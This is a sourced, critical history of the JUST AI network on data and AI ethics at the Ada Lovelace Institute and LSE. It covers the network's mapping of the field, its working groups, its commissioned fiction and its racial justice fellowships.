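# The JUST AI network at the Ada Lovelace Institute and LSE, 2020–2022

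## Who set up JUST AI and what it was for

JUST AI (Joining Up Society and Technology in AI) was a British research network on data and AI ethics. The field covers research and practice on what is right and wrong in making and using data-driven systems, such as software that assesses pupils, judges job candidates or picks out faces in a crowd for the police. The Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) funded the network, the Ada Lovelace Institute in London hosted it from 2020 to 2022, and Alison Powell, a media scholar at the London School of Economics (LSE), led it. When it began, people in philosophy, law, computer science and several other disciplines were working on these questions, often with little contact between them. The founders wanted to put them in touch, and Powell also wanted to change what they worked on.

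### The three partners

AHRC belongs to UK Research and Innovation, Britain's national research funder, and supports work across the arts and humanities. The Ada Lovelace Institute (the Institute) was two years old when JUST AI started. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, announced it in March 2018 as a £5 million body to examine the ethical and social issues arising from data, algorithms and AI, as the trade association techUK (2018) reported. The Institute has its own governing board but is legally part of the Foundation, which employs its staff, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Annual Report 2020* (2021).

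According to the Ada Lovelace Institute (2022), its relationship with AHRC began in 2019, when it started advising AHRC on how to support the young field of AI ethics through fellowships, research funding and policy expertise. The same account calls JUST AI a "pilot". LSE supplied the director and a base for research staff. It advertised the network's first research post in its Department of Media and Communications, for someone who would work between LSE and the Institute, in collaboration with a steering committee and the Institute's board (LSE, *Research Officer*).

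Sources differ on who established and led JUST AI. *Research network for ethical AI launched in the UK*, in Computer Weekly, describes the initiative as led by the Institute in partnership with AHRC. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *JUST AI* page describes an "independent network" that Powell led and the Institute supported. JUST AI's own website credited Powell with establishing it. In her first post about the network, Powell wrote that AHRC and the Institute were partnering to establish it and that she had "recently agreed to instigate" it, which suggests that AHRC, the funder, and the Institute, the host, had the idea before she became involved. None of these descriptions makes clear how AHRC, the Institute and Powell divided authority over the work.

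The size of AHRC's main grant is not public. The nearest figures are in the Nuffield Foundation's accounts, which list restricted grants (money given for a specific purpose) in support of the Institute of £150,000 in 2019 and £620,000 in 2020. The Institute spent £145,000 of its restricted money in 2020 and carried the rest forward. These grants cannot all be credited to JUST AI, because the accounts give no breakdown by donor and AHRC also funded three other Institute projects, on recommendation systems, AI and genomics, and research ethics. Any amount AHRC paid LSE directly is also not public. The only AHRC sum identified as JUST AI funding is the £40,000 for the racial justice fellowships, which appears in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *JUST AI Visiting Fellowship* notice.

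### The launch

AHRC announced the network on 5 February 2020, as Research Professional News reported. Its stated aim was to build a multidisciplinary research base around "just AI", meaning ethical AI that works for the common good and is effectively governed and regulated. Powell gave the name a second sense. She wanted work on the social side of AI to cut through hype and "techno-solutionism", the habit of treating social problems as if technology alone could fix them.

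The founders planned to connect researchers and practitioners from philosophy, law, media and communications, human-computer interaction, ethnography, design, data science, computer science and the social sciences. Computer Weekly reported that the promised results included workshops, written and creative work, peer-reviewed articles, a "common infrastructure" for later collaborations, and ways of turning evidence into guidance, regulation and design. This was a lot to achieve in the network's initial term of one year, and the reported aims included no measure of whether it had succeeded.

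Carly Kind, the Institute's director, expected the network to connect research on technical solutions with an understanding of social and ethical values and impact, and so help ensure that AI "serves the common good". Edward Harcourt, AHRC's director of research, strategy and innovation, emphasised public confidence. He said that for society to benefit from AI, people need to be assured that its makers develop and deploy it responsibly. Both statements present the problem largely as a lack of connections and expertise. Powell partly shared that view, but she also thought something was wrong with how most people were doing AI ethics.

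### Powell's case against principles

Her founding post, which the Institute published and LSE's media blog then reprinted, opens with a complaint about the previous year's AI ethics frameworks. Dozens had appeared, each offering high-level principles to help corporations and other large organisations do the right thing. A typical framework is a short list of values, such as fairness, transparency and accountability.

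She then observes that the digital world is still full of inequality and concludes that another set of principles will not help. This observation alone proves little, because inequality long predates the frameworks. Her argument depends on her next claim, that attention to high-level principles "squeezes out justice", whether social, economic or racial, along with questions about the common good.

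The post does not explain how the squeezing happens, but JUST AI later offered an explanation on its website: high-level principles can ignore the social context and incentives that make technology unjust. Suppose a bank promises that its lending software will be fair, and tests that the software treats similar applicants alike. The bank can keep that promise without asking why some neighbourhoods have so few applicants whom the software would count as creditworthy, or who profits. In 2020 Powell asserted that AI ethics as a whole overlooked such questions, and the network's mapping of the field later gave her some support.

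Powell proposed that researchers treat ethics as a practice, studying what people who make and use technology do, how those habits relate to power, and how both might change. The purpose of such change is human flourishing, which philosophers call eudaimonia. Powell applied the idea to health, care, transport and cities, and extended it beyond people because the flourishing of other living things is also at stake in a climate emergency. The network would therefore move ethics "away from discussions of consequence" and towards long-term flourishing, care and the development of people's capabilities.

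Philosophers would call this a turn towards virtue ethics, which starts from what it is to live well, and away from consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. Powell's target shifts slightly, as she begins by attacking principles and ends by setting aside consequences. A list of principles need not be consequentialist, and her own concern with inequality is partly a concern with results.

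She acknowledged a weakness in the proposal, writing that it is an open question whether "virtuous self-improvement" can influence technology in a setting of powerful companies, venture capital expectations and continuing injustice. This doubt is serious because an engineer who reflects on care must still answer to a manager and meet a launch date. More than a year later, Powell (2021) raised a similar question in *JUST AI*. One of the network's working groups was looking for incentives that would encourage more ethical behaviour early in product development, and she acknowledged that some people doubt whether ethical principles and the market can be aligned at all.

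A defender of written principles could also object that they give outsiders something to check a company against, and may give a regulator something to enforce, whereas "practice" and "flourishing" give them very little to check or enforce. Powell does not answer this directly in her posts about the network. She comes nearest in a later update marking the launch of the network's website, where she argued that without collaboration between the humanities, the sciences and design, the big ethical questions can shrink into "tick-boxes of compliance". That leaves room for harms like the downgrading of British students' exam results in 2020, or the racialised policing associated with PredPol, an American crime-prediction tool.

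On this view, being easy to check is part of the problem, because an organisation can pass the check and still do harm. That is plausible, but the examples don't establish it. Powell does not show that the exam grading had passed an ethics checklist, and a better check might have caught the problem. She could have made a stronger case by arguing that high-level principles are not very enforceable either. Nobody can enforce "be fair" until somebody has settled what counts as fair, and to whom, and those are the questions she wanted researchers to spend their time on. Her definition of just AI included effective governance and regulation from the beginning, but she did not explain how studying practice would lead to rules that a regulator could use.

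### What "humanities-led" meant

The partners called JUST AI "humanities-led" from the start, which in practice described its questions and some of its methods. In May 2021 Powell's examples of these questions included who and what matters, and who is "given space to exist". In her later update, they were what is good, how people should act, and what they need to flourish. The network drew its methods from creative writing, design, philosophy, feminist studies and black studies. For instance, it commissioned science fiction writers to write short stories based on the work of early-career AI researchers, then used the stories to start public discussions.

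The approach also included quantitative work. The team analysed data on thousands of published papers, and read some of them closely to see what their authors meant by a word like "justice". The approach was humanistic in how it treated the results. Powell held that no map of a field is complete or objective, and she offered the network's maps for others to add to and dispute. *The JUST AI network*, a conference abstract by Hickman, Powell and Bard (2021), went further and argued that research "makes a network appear" rather than describing one that already existed.

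By May 2021 Powell had condensed the programme into three aims: to describe the people, ideas and institutions involved in data and AI ethics; to intervene among them to foster more interdisciplinary work and more diverse perspectives; and to make room for conversations on neglected or difficult topics, including racial justice, the refusal of technology, sustainability and ethics inside AI firms. The launch announcement had focused mostly on connecting people, a less ambitious aim than intervening and one whose success is easier to judge.

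### The team

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *About JUST AI* page lists the network's staff as a director, two full-time researchers, a graduate research assistant and a visiting postdoctoral fellow. They did research, supported the racial justice fellows and ran the networking and public events.

Powell had been at LSE since 2010 and studied how people's values shape the technology they build. Before JUST AI she had worked on open-source software, smart cities and ways of explaining automated decisions. Her LSE profile says she also advised the Africa Just AI project, which is separate from JUST AI.

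Judging by their job titles, the two researchers were Louise Hickman and Imre Bárd. Hickman was Senior Research Officer. According to LSE's *Dr Louise Hickman* page, she had a doctorate in communication from the University of California, San Diego, and studied the automation of access for disabled people, including the work of the stenographers who produce live captions. Bárd, a Research Officer, was finishing a PhD in social research methodology at LSE and worked mainly on mapping the British field, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. The research assistant was Imogen Fairbairn, an LSE master's student who had previously run programmes for arts organisations in the United States, according to the Institute. The Institute's list does not include the visiting fellow's name.

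The people who ran this humanities-led network came mostly from communication studies and social research. That fits their work, which was closer to studying a community of researchers than to writing moral philosophy.

### Timeline, 2020–2022

Sources give different dates for JUST AI. The Institute says it supported the network from 2020 to 2022, while Powell's LSE profile lists her as director from 2019 to 2023. The earlier start may refer to preparations before the public launch, but the profile doesn't explain it. The dates below are those of public events and published plans.

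- **5 February 2020:** AHRC and the Institute launch JUST AI, with Powell as director and an initial term of one year.
- **April 2020:** The first research post is due to start, on a 13-month contract. According to the Nuffield Foundation, AHRC grants extra money this month for four fellowships on racial justice and AI.
- **10 August 2020:** The network opens its £40,000 call for fellowship projects.
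- **12 October 2020:** The Institute names the fellows, in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Announcing the four JUST AI AHRC-funded Fellowships to address racial justice* (2020). Their projects are to run until April 2021.
- **6 May 2021:** Powell publishes her overview of the project and its three aims, the first in a planned series of weekly posts.
- **2021:** The network holds a week of public dialogues and workshops under the title "Prototyping AI ethics futures".
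- **2022:** LSE takes over from the Institute as host.

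## How the network mapped AI ethics research and brought people together

To connect people working on data and AI ethics, the JUST AI team first studied who they were, what they wrote about and whom they already worked with. The team called this study its mapping. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How we work*, the mapping combined a review of the academic literature with bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, and a closer look at selected themes such as justice. The team then used the publication data and its own networking to choose topics for discussion groups and commissions.

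### Choosing the search terms

Collecting papers from a database requires search terms, and this field had no agreed boundaries. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping AI and data ethics*, a narrow definition would leave out important parts of the discussion, while a broad one would dilute the results. Many people who write about ethically important matters never use the word "ethics", and the Institute thought this might be especially true of the less dominant perspectives it most wanted to include. A paper on how welfare software treats migrants, for instance, might use the word "surveillance" instead, and a search for "AI ethics" would miss it.

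The team therefore built its list of terms gradually. It ran a small survey of people working on AI and data ethics in Britain, added topics from the literature review, and then invited researchers and practitioners to check and extend the list. This was sensible, though the list probably still leans towards the interests of people the team already knew how to reach.

### From papers to network pictures

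The team gathered thousands of papers, both peer-reviewed journal articles and preprints, which authors post before review. It built a network from the authors' institutions, international collaborations and co-authors, and the keywords they had assigned to their papers.

| Invented paper | Authors | Keywords |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ahmed, Brown | fairness, machine learning |
| 2 | Brown, Chen | fairness, policing |
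| 3 | Diaz, Evans | data justice, policing |

In a co-authorship network, each author is a dot, and a line joins any two people who have written a paper together. Brown has lines to Ahmed and Chen, while Diaz and Evans form a separate pair. In a keyword network, each dot is a keyword, and a line joins two that appear on the same paper. Here the same three papers form a single chain instead of two separate groups, because "policing" appears on both the second and third papers. With thousands of papers, software usually places closely linked dots near each other, so that groups show up as clusters.

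For its early maps, the team searched Web of Science, a large academic database, for papers matching "AI ethics", "data ethics", "data justice" or "responsible AI". One map linked authors to papers and another linked papers to journals. The papers fell into largely distinct clusters and appeared in different journals, though a handful of journals, such as *Science and Engineering Ethics*, connected the clusters. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that a wider search might change this pattern, but noted that earlier bibliometric studies of computer ethics had found similar divisions between disciplines.

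*Otherwises, and the contribution of the arts and humanities to ethical AI* (2021), Powell's essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, describes a later analysis of ten years of scholarship. The team mapped papers whose abstracts contained words like "ethics", "moral" and "virtue", and found a conversation "much bigger than many people expect". The papers came from computer science, law and philosophy, but also from geography, anthropology, English and history. This is compatible with the separate clusters in the early maps, since many disciplines can work on the same problem but rarely work together. Powell reported that research in Britain clustered around certain topics and approaches, even though the ethical issues cut across all of them.

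### The gap between data justice and AI ethics

The clearest result concerned data justice, the study of how data systems spread power, benefit and harm among groups of people. In May 2021 Powell published a map that showed articles as orange dots and authors as purple ones. Papers on data justice sat on the left, and justice-related papers within AI ethics sat on the right. She described the two discussions as "rather disconnected", with only a few authors linking them.

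This supports a milder version of Powell's founding complaint that a focus on high-level principles draws attention away from justice. People in AI ethics did write about justice, but they had little overlap with the researchers who wrote about data justice. Powell also reported that racial justice was at the margins of the field in the first maps and research, and said this was why the network created its racial justice fellowships.

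The map shows only who wrote what. Researchers on the two sides may have read each other, cited each other or argued at conferences, and a map of citations might look more connected. Powell gave no count of the papers or the linking authors. She also did not compare this gap with those between other neighbouring specialisms, so it is hard to tell whether it was unusually wide. A map like this also cannot explain why a gap exists. Two clusters could result from different journals, separate funding, or a deliberate choice by data justice researchers to keep their distance from a field close to industry.

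When the researchers read the data justice papers closely, they found several understandings of justice, with different histories, in what had looked like one compact group. A keyword search can't pick up these differences because it matches the word "justice" whatever it means.

### How the team answered the charge that maps are partial

These results depend on the choice of database and search terms. The team conceded this from the start, and the Ada Lovelace Institute called all mappings "unavoidably partial, biased and incomplete". Powell had invited others to add to the maps and dispute them, and cited critical cartographers, who study the power of maps, for the idea that every map creates its own territory. The abstract for Birkbeck's talk *The JUST AI Project* describes the team's use of bibliometrics as "descriptive and generative". It was meant to show who contributes to the field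 and to suggest what to investigate next by other methods.

In the same conference paper, Hickman and colleagues wrote that because research makes a network appear, they wanted to use networking not only to find clusters of researchers but also to reach people at the edge of the field and build lasting connections through care and solidarity. The team used similar language for its work on justice. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *JUST AI blog* lists a post called "Networking with care part 1: Mapping 'justice'", whose summary mentions map-making alongside "relationship construction".

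This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the maps for leaving people out, because a map that prompts those people to speak up is useful. It is less help to a reader who wants to know how a particular map is biased. That depends on the search terms, and Powell gave only three examples of those used for the ten-year analysis. If the others were similar, the search favoured authors who use the vocabulary of moral philosophy, which is the bias the Institute had warned about.

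### The reflection prototype

Publication data also miss activists, engineers and others who seldom write academic papers. JUST AI's online survey, called the reflection prototype, could include them. Powell announced in early May 2021 that the survey would open the following week. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Prototyping AI ethics futures* (2021) later gave the launch date as 21 June.

Users answered questions about their interests, personal history, intellectual direction and involvement in data and AI. After a couple of minutes, the software drew each user a branching network, which the team called a "fingerprint", showing how their contribution to thinking about ethics and justice related to other people's. Users could consider, for example, how funding affected what they published. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *JUST AI reflection prototype* encouraged people to share screenshots on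 Twitter, compare fingerprints and join a Discord server, an online chat space, to meet others with similar or conflicting interests.

The tool was meant both to help people reflect and to provide evidence about the field. Powell wrote that the team was not collecting responses to fill blank spaces on a map, and she wanted the survey to stay open indefinitely so that patterns could emerge over time. But the Ada Lovelace Institute also said that the data would support research into the field's history, breadth and diversity. The prototype could work well as an aid to reflection for ten people in a room, but evidence about the whole field would require many more participants and some way of knowing who had chosen not to take part.

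There are no public figures on how many people used it. In her later update on the network, Powell said the team had used its tools in workshops with researchers and activists, but she did not describe what participants did differently afterwards.

### The three working groups

JUST AI also set up standing working groups for discussion, which could commission research and art. Powell described them as "lab spaces" where academics and people from industry met repeatedly, in private or in public, to define a theme and learn from each other. The network also planned "OpenLab" conversations about the field in its British context and ran a discussion series on decolonial perspectives on AI.

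**Rights, access and refusal.** Hickman led this group with Alexa Hagerty, a researcher at the University of Cambridge. It asked when people can refuse a technology, and whether feminist theory, decolonial theory and critical disability studies offer ways to think about refusal that human rights law does not. Critical disability studies examines how societies produce disability through the design of buildings, tools and institutions.

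A disabled person who relies on captioning software to follow a lecture cannot easily refuse it, even if it works badly or collects their data. In *Meet the team*, Hickman (2021) asked how disabled people could opt out of the terms attached to accessible technology, and whether refusing technology is "antithetical to access". At an earlier Ada Lovelace Institute public event, *Access as a responsible technology?*, the designer Sara Hendren and Sarah Drinkwater of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, discussed what disability-led design could teach people who build AI. They also asked how designers decide whether to include data that fall outside the norm.

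The group commissioned research and artwork, and Powell credits it with leading to a research programme called Crip AI. ("Crip" is a slur that disability activists have reclaimed.) Hickman defined Crip AI as work that resists the automation of access and values the care and expertise of the people who provide it. Crip AI does not reject technology as such. For example, a stenographer who writes live captions makes judgements about what a speaker means, and an institution that buys software instead may not notice that those judgements are missing.

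The work won Hickman the 2021 Award Lecture for Science and the Arts, as the British Science Festival's *Crip AI* (2021) announced. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *British Science Festival 2022* (2022) lists her on the programme again the next year. By then she had moved to that centre, in Cambridge. JUST AI can take only part of the credit, since Hickman was studying stenographers before she joined. She continued to co-convene the group, according to her biography for InterAccess' *Terra Firma*, an arts project of 2023–2025.

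The **Ethics in practice** group looked for incentives for ethical behaviour early in product development and asked how a company could anticipate the later effects of what it builds. Its June 2021 panel included Libby Kinsey of the online grocer Ocado, William Isaac of the AI company DeepMind, the philosopher Shannon Vallor, and Mona Sloane of New York University.

A panel is a modest result for such a practical question. Powell later named racial justice, the refusal group and sustainability as three areas that had generated ongoing work. She did not include the group that dealt most directly with companies, and she gave no reason.

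The third group, which the network came to call Deep Sustainability, asked whether data and AI could open new ecological possibilities or would reinforce the extractive practices behind the climate emergency. It also asked whether judging this requires new ideas of justice, such as justice between generations or between places. For example, a data centre may serve users in one country with minerals and labour from another, and a test of whether its software treats those users fairly would not detect that imbalance between the countries.

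In May 2021 the group was preparing a reading list, a plan for commissions, and partnerships in Britain and abroad. Powell later said its members included the artists and researchers Samir Bhowmik and Monai de Paula Antunes, the art groups Matterlurgy and Disnovation, people from the technology industry, and experts in environmental activism. She did not say which of the planned commissions and partnerships went ahead.

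### Science fiction and the missing book

JUST AI commissioned fiction to get researchers and the public to consider futures that the usual debates ignore. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Almost future AI* explained that machine learning systems predict the future from past observations, and that when institutions act on those predictions they can close off other possibilities. Fiction might help people imagine some of these alternatives.

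The network commissioned the pieces from poets and fiction writers in summer 2020. Irenosen Okojie, Adam Marek and Tania Hershman discussed their unfinished work at an online salon on 19 November 2020, which the Ada Lovelace Institute had announced in *Almost future AI* (2020). The salon was part of the Being Human Festival of the humanities. Audience members commented on the work, and the writers then continued writing.

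At a second salon, on 3 March 2021, Hershman read "Bootstrap Heaven" and Marek read "Poppins", according to the programme for Birkbeck's *Almost Future AI*. They then talked with the philosopher Yasemin J. Erden and members of the art collective Squirrel Nation. The organisers did not record the event, because they wanted to keep it intimate.

Powell explained the theory behind this in "Otherwises". She argued that people often treat technology as a system to optimise, and that the humanities can weaken this habit by showing an "otherwise", a world organised differently. One of her examples is Ursula K. Le Guin's novel *The Dispossessed*, in which a scientist travels from an anarchist planet to a capitalist one and the reader sees the failings of both. Powell sees imagining such a world as an ethical act in itself because it unsettles assumptions about who holds power.

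In the essay, Powell also responds to the philosopher John Tasioulas, who had described AI ethics in terms of pluralism, procedures and participation. She wanted to replace "procedures" with "practices", in line with her founding post. She argued that somebody must already have the authority to set a procedure, and that people can be "sent through" one without acting for themselves. Her argument has some merit, but procedures also protect people with little power. Someone refused a loan by an automated system may care more about a fixed right of appeal than about the lender's practices. Powell does not discuss this protection in the essay or give an example of a story that changed what a researcher went on to study.

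In May 2021 Powell mentioned a forthcoming book. That July she wrote that the network would publish the stories and an essay, with excerpts from the public discussions, towards the end of the year. No such book appears to have come out, and she did not mention one when she described the salons in a later update.

At least one story was probably published another way. Marek's collection *The Universe Delivers the Enemy You Need*, from Comma Press, includes "Poppins", which Mond (2024) grouped with other stories about the uneasy integration of technology in *Ian Mond Reviews The Universe Delivers The Enemy You Need*. *You don't need it but you want it*, by Hedgecock, describes the story's machine intelligence as addressing its owner first as a user manual, then as a salesman and finally as something more sinister. The story's title and subject make it very likely the one Marek read in 2021.

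### The June 2021 events week

The network brought most of this work together in "Prototyping AI ethics futures", a series of events held online and in person from 21 to 25 June 2021. Powell called it the project's flagship series in *JUST AI project Events Week*. On the Monday, AHRC's Edward Harcourt chaired a conversation between Powell, Gina Neff of Oxford and Hetan Shah, chief executive of the British Academy, about the network map and the underdeveloped connections it showed. The following days covered the environment, refusal, racial justice (with a panel of the racial justice fellows) and ethics inside organisations. Powell also led a "data walk", and other sessions covered the high street and the team's ideas about networking.

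The panels generally explored complications in their subjects rather than seeking recommendations. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Prototyping AI ethics futures*, the Wednesday session was to include Mara Mills, a media scholar at New York University, presenting examples of refusal, among them a collection of talking books from a lesbian separatist Braille press. Alex Taylor of City, University of London, was to question the habit of treating access as a problem that technology solves, and Crystal Lee of MIT was to examine the stories technology companies tell about disability.

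The Institute put recordings of the events online, but attendance figures are not public. The mapping offered a better way to judge whether the network was connecting people. The team could have repeated its analysis on newer papers to check whether more authors were linking data justice with AI ethics, although it would have struggled to separate JUST AI's influence from other developments in the field. Powell reported no such follow-up in her later update.

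## The racial justice fellowships

JUST AI's first maps showed racial justice at the margins of the field, and the network set up the fellowships to try to change that. On 10 August 2020 the network and the Institute offered £40,000 of AHRC money for projects that would find and fill gaps in ethical thinking about data, AI and racial justice. Two months later they made four awards to five people. The public record covers the selection process in detail but has much less on what the fellows produced.

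### The citation finding

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Call for proposals* (2020) justified the fund with an early result from JUST AI's research. It reported that the most frequently cited papers in British AI ethics were by White scholars and drew mainly on European and North American philosophy. It added that research in Britain tended to sustain "anti-Blackness within the AI field", citing Devin Guillory's paper *Combating Anti-Blackness in the AI Community*, whose title refers to AI researchers in general, not Britain specifically.

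The call contains no sample, count or method for the citation finding, so it is unclear how many papers the team ranked, what made a paper British, or how the team knew the authors' race. Publication databases do not normally record race, so somebody would have had to ask the authors or guess from names and photographs. The call does not refer to a fuller write-up, and Powell gave no citation counts or figures on race in her May 2021 overview. In the trade press, Research Live's *New funding for racial justice AI and data projects* mentions the philosophy but not the authors' race.

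The finding is plausible, but its meaning depends on the share of White scholars in the field as a whole, which the call does not give. Suppose nine in ten people writing on AI ethics in Britain were White. Most of the highly cited papers would then have White authors even if readers cited everybody at the same rate, and the remedy would be to bring more people into the field. If only six in ten were White and the top papers were still all theirs, the problem would be whom researchers read and cite. A fellowship is better suited to bringing people into the field, since it gives a newcomer some money and a known institution's name to publish under, but it does little to change whom other researchers cite. Powell told Research Live only that the fund would "go some way towards starting to redress" the imbalance.

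The dominance of European and North American philosophy is a separate problem, and a more varied group of authors would not necessarily solve it. Scholars of any race can write about Kant or about ubuntu, a southern African tradition that grounds personhood in relations with others. The Institute listed Black and indigenous ethical traditions first among its suggested topics. None of the published descriptions of the four winning projects names a particular non-European tradition, though two use the word "decolonial" or "decolonising".

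The call came seven weeks after the Ada Lovelace Institute published *Society and people* (19 June 2020), in which it responded to the murder of George Floyd by asking what it should do about systemic racial injustice. The paper's title included the phrase "cleaning up our own house". The Nuffield Foundation dates AHRC's extra money for the fellowships to April 2020, the month before Floyd's death. If that date is right, the fellowships were planned before that summer's protests.

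### How the Institute chose the fellows

The Ada Lovelace Institute promised "at least four" grants of £10,000 from a fund of £40,000, which was enough for only four. It set aside two for research, one for a creative project on data, AI, Blackness and racial justice, and one for a policy brief that would draw on the other fellows' work. The recipients would be the Institute's first visiting fellows. Their affiliation would last six months and include mentoring and access to the Institute's staff and contacts.

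Applicants had twenty days to send a CV and a letter of interest containing a proposal of up to 500 words. They didn't need a degree or institutional backing, and could live anywhere, provided they explained how the project connected with experiences in Britain.

For the research grants, the Institute borrowed five criteria from *Dismantling Systemic Racism at the Oxford Internet Institute*, a template for changing a department of the University of Oxford:

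- **Research agenda:** how substantively the applicant's research engages with social justice.
- **Public and community-based scholarship:** whether the applicant has worked beyond the academy, for example through exhibitions, films, community organising or research that supports underrepresented groups.
- **Service:** what the applicant has done to increase social justice, including through mentoring.
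- **Teaching and mentorship:** how clearly the applicant's teaching and teaching materials show a commitment to racial and social justice.
- **Perspective and experience:** how far the applicant's outlook differs from those already in the network, considering race, ethnicity, gender, disability and personal identity.

These criteria assess the person much more than the project. They also fit awkwardly with the open eligibility rules, because a template written for a university department rewards academic work. A community organiser might score well on public work but have no teaching materials. The call did not give the weight of each criterion or explain how the selectors would learn about an applicant's identity from a CV and a letter. Applicants for the policy and creative grants faced a simpler test, a "demonstrable record" of relevant experience and expertise.

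More than a year later, when it advertised for somebody to evaluate the programme, the Institute described the selection differently. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *A co-produced evaluation of the JUST AI fellowship programme* (2021), the process had sought to balance the qualities of the project against those of the applicant, to reward potential and emerging talent over previous funding or recognition, and to help redress the underrepresentation of people from racialised communities in public-facing research, creative and policy roles. Rewarding potential can be reconciled with asking for a demonstrable record if experience and recognition are different things, as they are for someone who has campaigned on policing for ten years without winning a grant. But the August 2020 call did not tell applicants that the selectors would prefer potential to recognition.

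Staff from the Institute and JUST AI were to check that applications met the minimum requirements and pass them to a Commissioning Board. The Board was to include representatives of the network, the Institute and AHRC, plus one scholar and one practitioner. Some of its members would then interview applicants, who would present their idea and discuss the mentoring and support they would need. Discussing support was considerate, because the scheme was open to people with no university or employer to help them. One Board member, Brittany Smith, was a policy and ethics researcher at DeepMind.

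When it named the winners, the Ada Lovelace Institute said it chose them for "synergies between the projects" and the interdisciplinary work these could support. Synergy was not among the criteria in the call. Choosing projects that fit together makes sense when one member of the group has to write a paper drawing on all the others' work, but a strong proposal could then lose because of what other applicants submitted.

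Powell later counted "anti-racist recruitment and assessment processes" among JUST AI's results. The short letter, the open eligibility and the conversation about support are reasonable ways to lower barriers. It is hard to judge whether they worked, because the Institute's announcements include no figures on the backgrounds of those who applied or were interviewed, and no comparison with an ordinary AHRC competition.

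### Ninety-eight proposals

The call drew 98 proposals from academics, policy researchers and creative practitioners. Four received awards, a success rate of 4.1 per cent. With so few awards, the 500-word limit saved applicants a lot of unpaid work. If each proposal took a day to prepare, the 94 unsuccessful ones took 94 days, and conventional applications of several thousand words would have taken far more.

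The citation finding placed racial justice at the edge of AI ethics, and the response shows that this was not due to a complete shortage of people who wanted to work on it. The number of proposals alone does not show how many were good or how many came from people new to the field.

The Institute said the network would try to engage as many of the applicants as possible and would convene working groups on specific issues of racial justice and AI ethics. None of the three groups Powell described the following May was devoted to racial justice, although the refusal group's questions included the critique of anti-Blackness. Powell did not describe what the network did for the other applicants in either her overview or her later update.

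### The fellows and their projects

**Yasmine Boudiaf**, a creative technologist and researcher, proposed a "radical ethical data practice framework". She planned to develop it with groups who had resisted extractive practices, in which outsiders take data or knowledge from a community and give little back. The framework would be a "Living Document", an online space that those groups could keep adding to. This was an unusual answer to the problem Powell had raised about ethical principles, because the people affected would write the framework and could change it later. It would have been hard to finish, since someone would have to maintain it and decide what to do when contributors disagreed.

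**Irene Fubara-Manuel**, a researcher and creative practitioner, chose to focus on the streaming tools used on British visa applications. Such tools sort applications into groups that can receive different levels of scrutiny. Fubara-Manuel aimed to move them away from automating a "hostile environment", the British government's name for policies meant to make life difficult for people without legal status, and towards a system that would welcome migrants whatever their background. Fubara-Manuel proposed combining ethnography, the close observation of people's lives, with participatory action research, in which the people concerned help carry out the study and use its results.

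That project gives the clearest example of a question that a general fairness principle can miss. A government could adjust a sorting tool until error rates were equal for applicants of different nationalities, without asking whether the visa system should treat applicants with suspicion at all. The project's focus may have widened during the fellowship. When the Ada Lovelace Institute listed the fellows' subjects for their public panel, it included "biometric surveillance" instead of migration algorithms.

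**Sarah Chander** held the policy grant. She led work on AI and non-discrimination as a senior policy advisor at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of organisations that campaign on rights online. She had previously worked at the European Network Against Racism on subjects including racial profiling and police brutality, according to Data & Society's *Sarah Chander*. Her task was to identify the most pervasive racial justice issues in British data and AI policy and to bring together the policy side of the fellowships.

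The creative award went to **Squirrel Nation**, a partnership between Erinma Ochu, a neuroscientist, filmmaker and curator, and Caroline Ward, an artist, designer and researcher. They proposed to re-enact the 1956 Dartmouth study, the US summer workshop that helped establish artificial intelligence as a field under that name. Their version was a "decolonising AI" reading group. Participants would read key texts aloud, discuss them and record the sessions, and the artists would edit the recordings into a "ceremonial, multimedia piece". Reading a founding text aloud with a different group can draw attention to its authors' assumptions, such as whose intelligence they had in mind.

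According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, Ochu and Ward's earlier public projects included an urban mushroom farm about the future of food and a moving-image piece, shown in a forest clearing, about how people and plants relate to red light. They also took part in JUST AI's fiction salons, linking the fellowships to the network's other creative work.

According to the call, the fellows would have weekly lab meetings with JUST AI. The Institute later described "bi-weekly" meetings in which the fellows supported each other's research and connected AI ethics with racial justice.

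### What £10,000 paid for

The Ada Lovelace Institute expected each final output to represent "sustained work" over four to six months. Spread over that time, a grant was worth £1,667 to £2,500 a month. Squirrel Nation had two members, so an equal split would have given each £833 to £1,250 a month.

The call did not specify hours. At an assumed rate of £200 a day, £10,000 covers 50 days, or roughly two days a week for six months. If a weekly lab meeting took half a day with preparation, 26 of them would use 13 of those days. A research fellow would have had 37 days left for a report of 8,000 to 10,000 words, plus a blog post, a symposium and a contribution to the policy brief. That is feasible for someone drawing on literature they already know, but very tight for ethnography or for a framework that several communities have to write together, because both depend on building trust with people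 who have other commitments.

Research expenses could have reduced the time further. The Institute offered to cover production costs for the creative project and to support design work for all the projects, but the call contains no similar offer for research costs such as travel or payments to participants.

Judging by the figures, the fellowship appears to have been a part-time award best suited to people with another income, such as Chander, who had a policy job. Unaffiliated researchers without other income could apply but would have found it difficult to live on the grant, which weakens the value of dropping the affiliation requirement. Any solution within £40,000 would have involved a trade-off. Two grants of £20,000 would have paid properly for more of the work, but would have halved the number of awards and lowered the success rate to about one in 49.

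### Planned and published work

The original timetable ended in April 2021. Setting the call's deliverables beside the public record gives this comparison:

| Planned output | Planned date | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| At least one blog post per project, about 1,000 words | From January 2021 | "Who gets to write the future?", featured on the profiles of Chander and Squirrel Nation |
| Symposium presenting the projects | April 2021, then May | Panel with all five fellows, June 2021 |
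| Two research reports or draft articles, 8,000–10,000 words each | By the end of the fellowship | Not listed on the Institute's fellowship page |
| Creative work for exhibition or publication | By the end of the fellowship | Readings described in the past tense; no exhibition or publication date given |
| Policy paper, about 10,000 words | By the end of the fellowship | Does not appear to be public |

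A missing publication does not prove that a fellow failed to deliver. A research fellow could meet the terms with a draft article fit to submit to a journal, and nobody outside the programme need have seen it. Work may also have appeared under other titles, or in the section of JUST AI's website for its creative projects.

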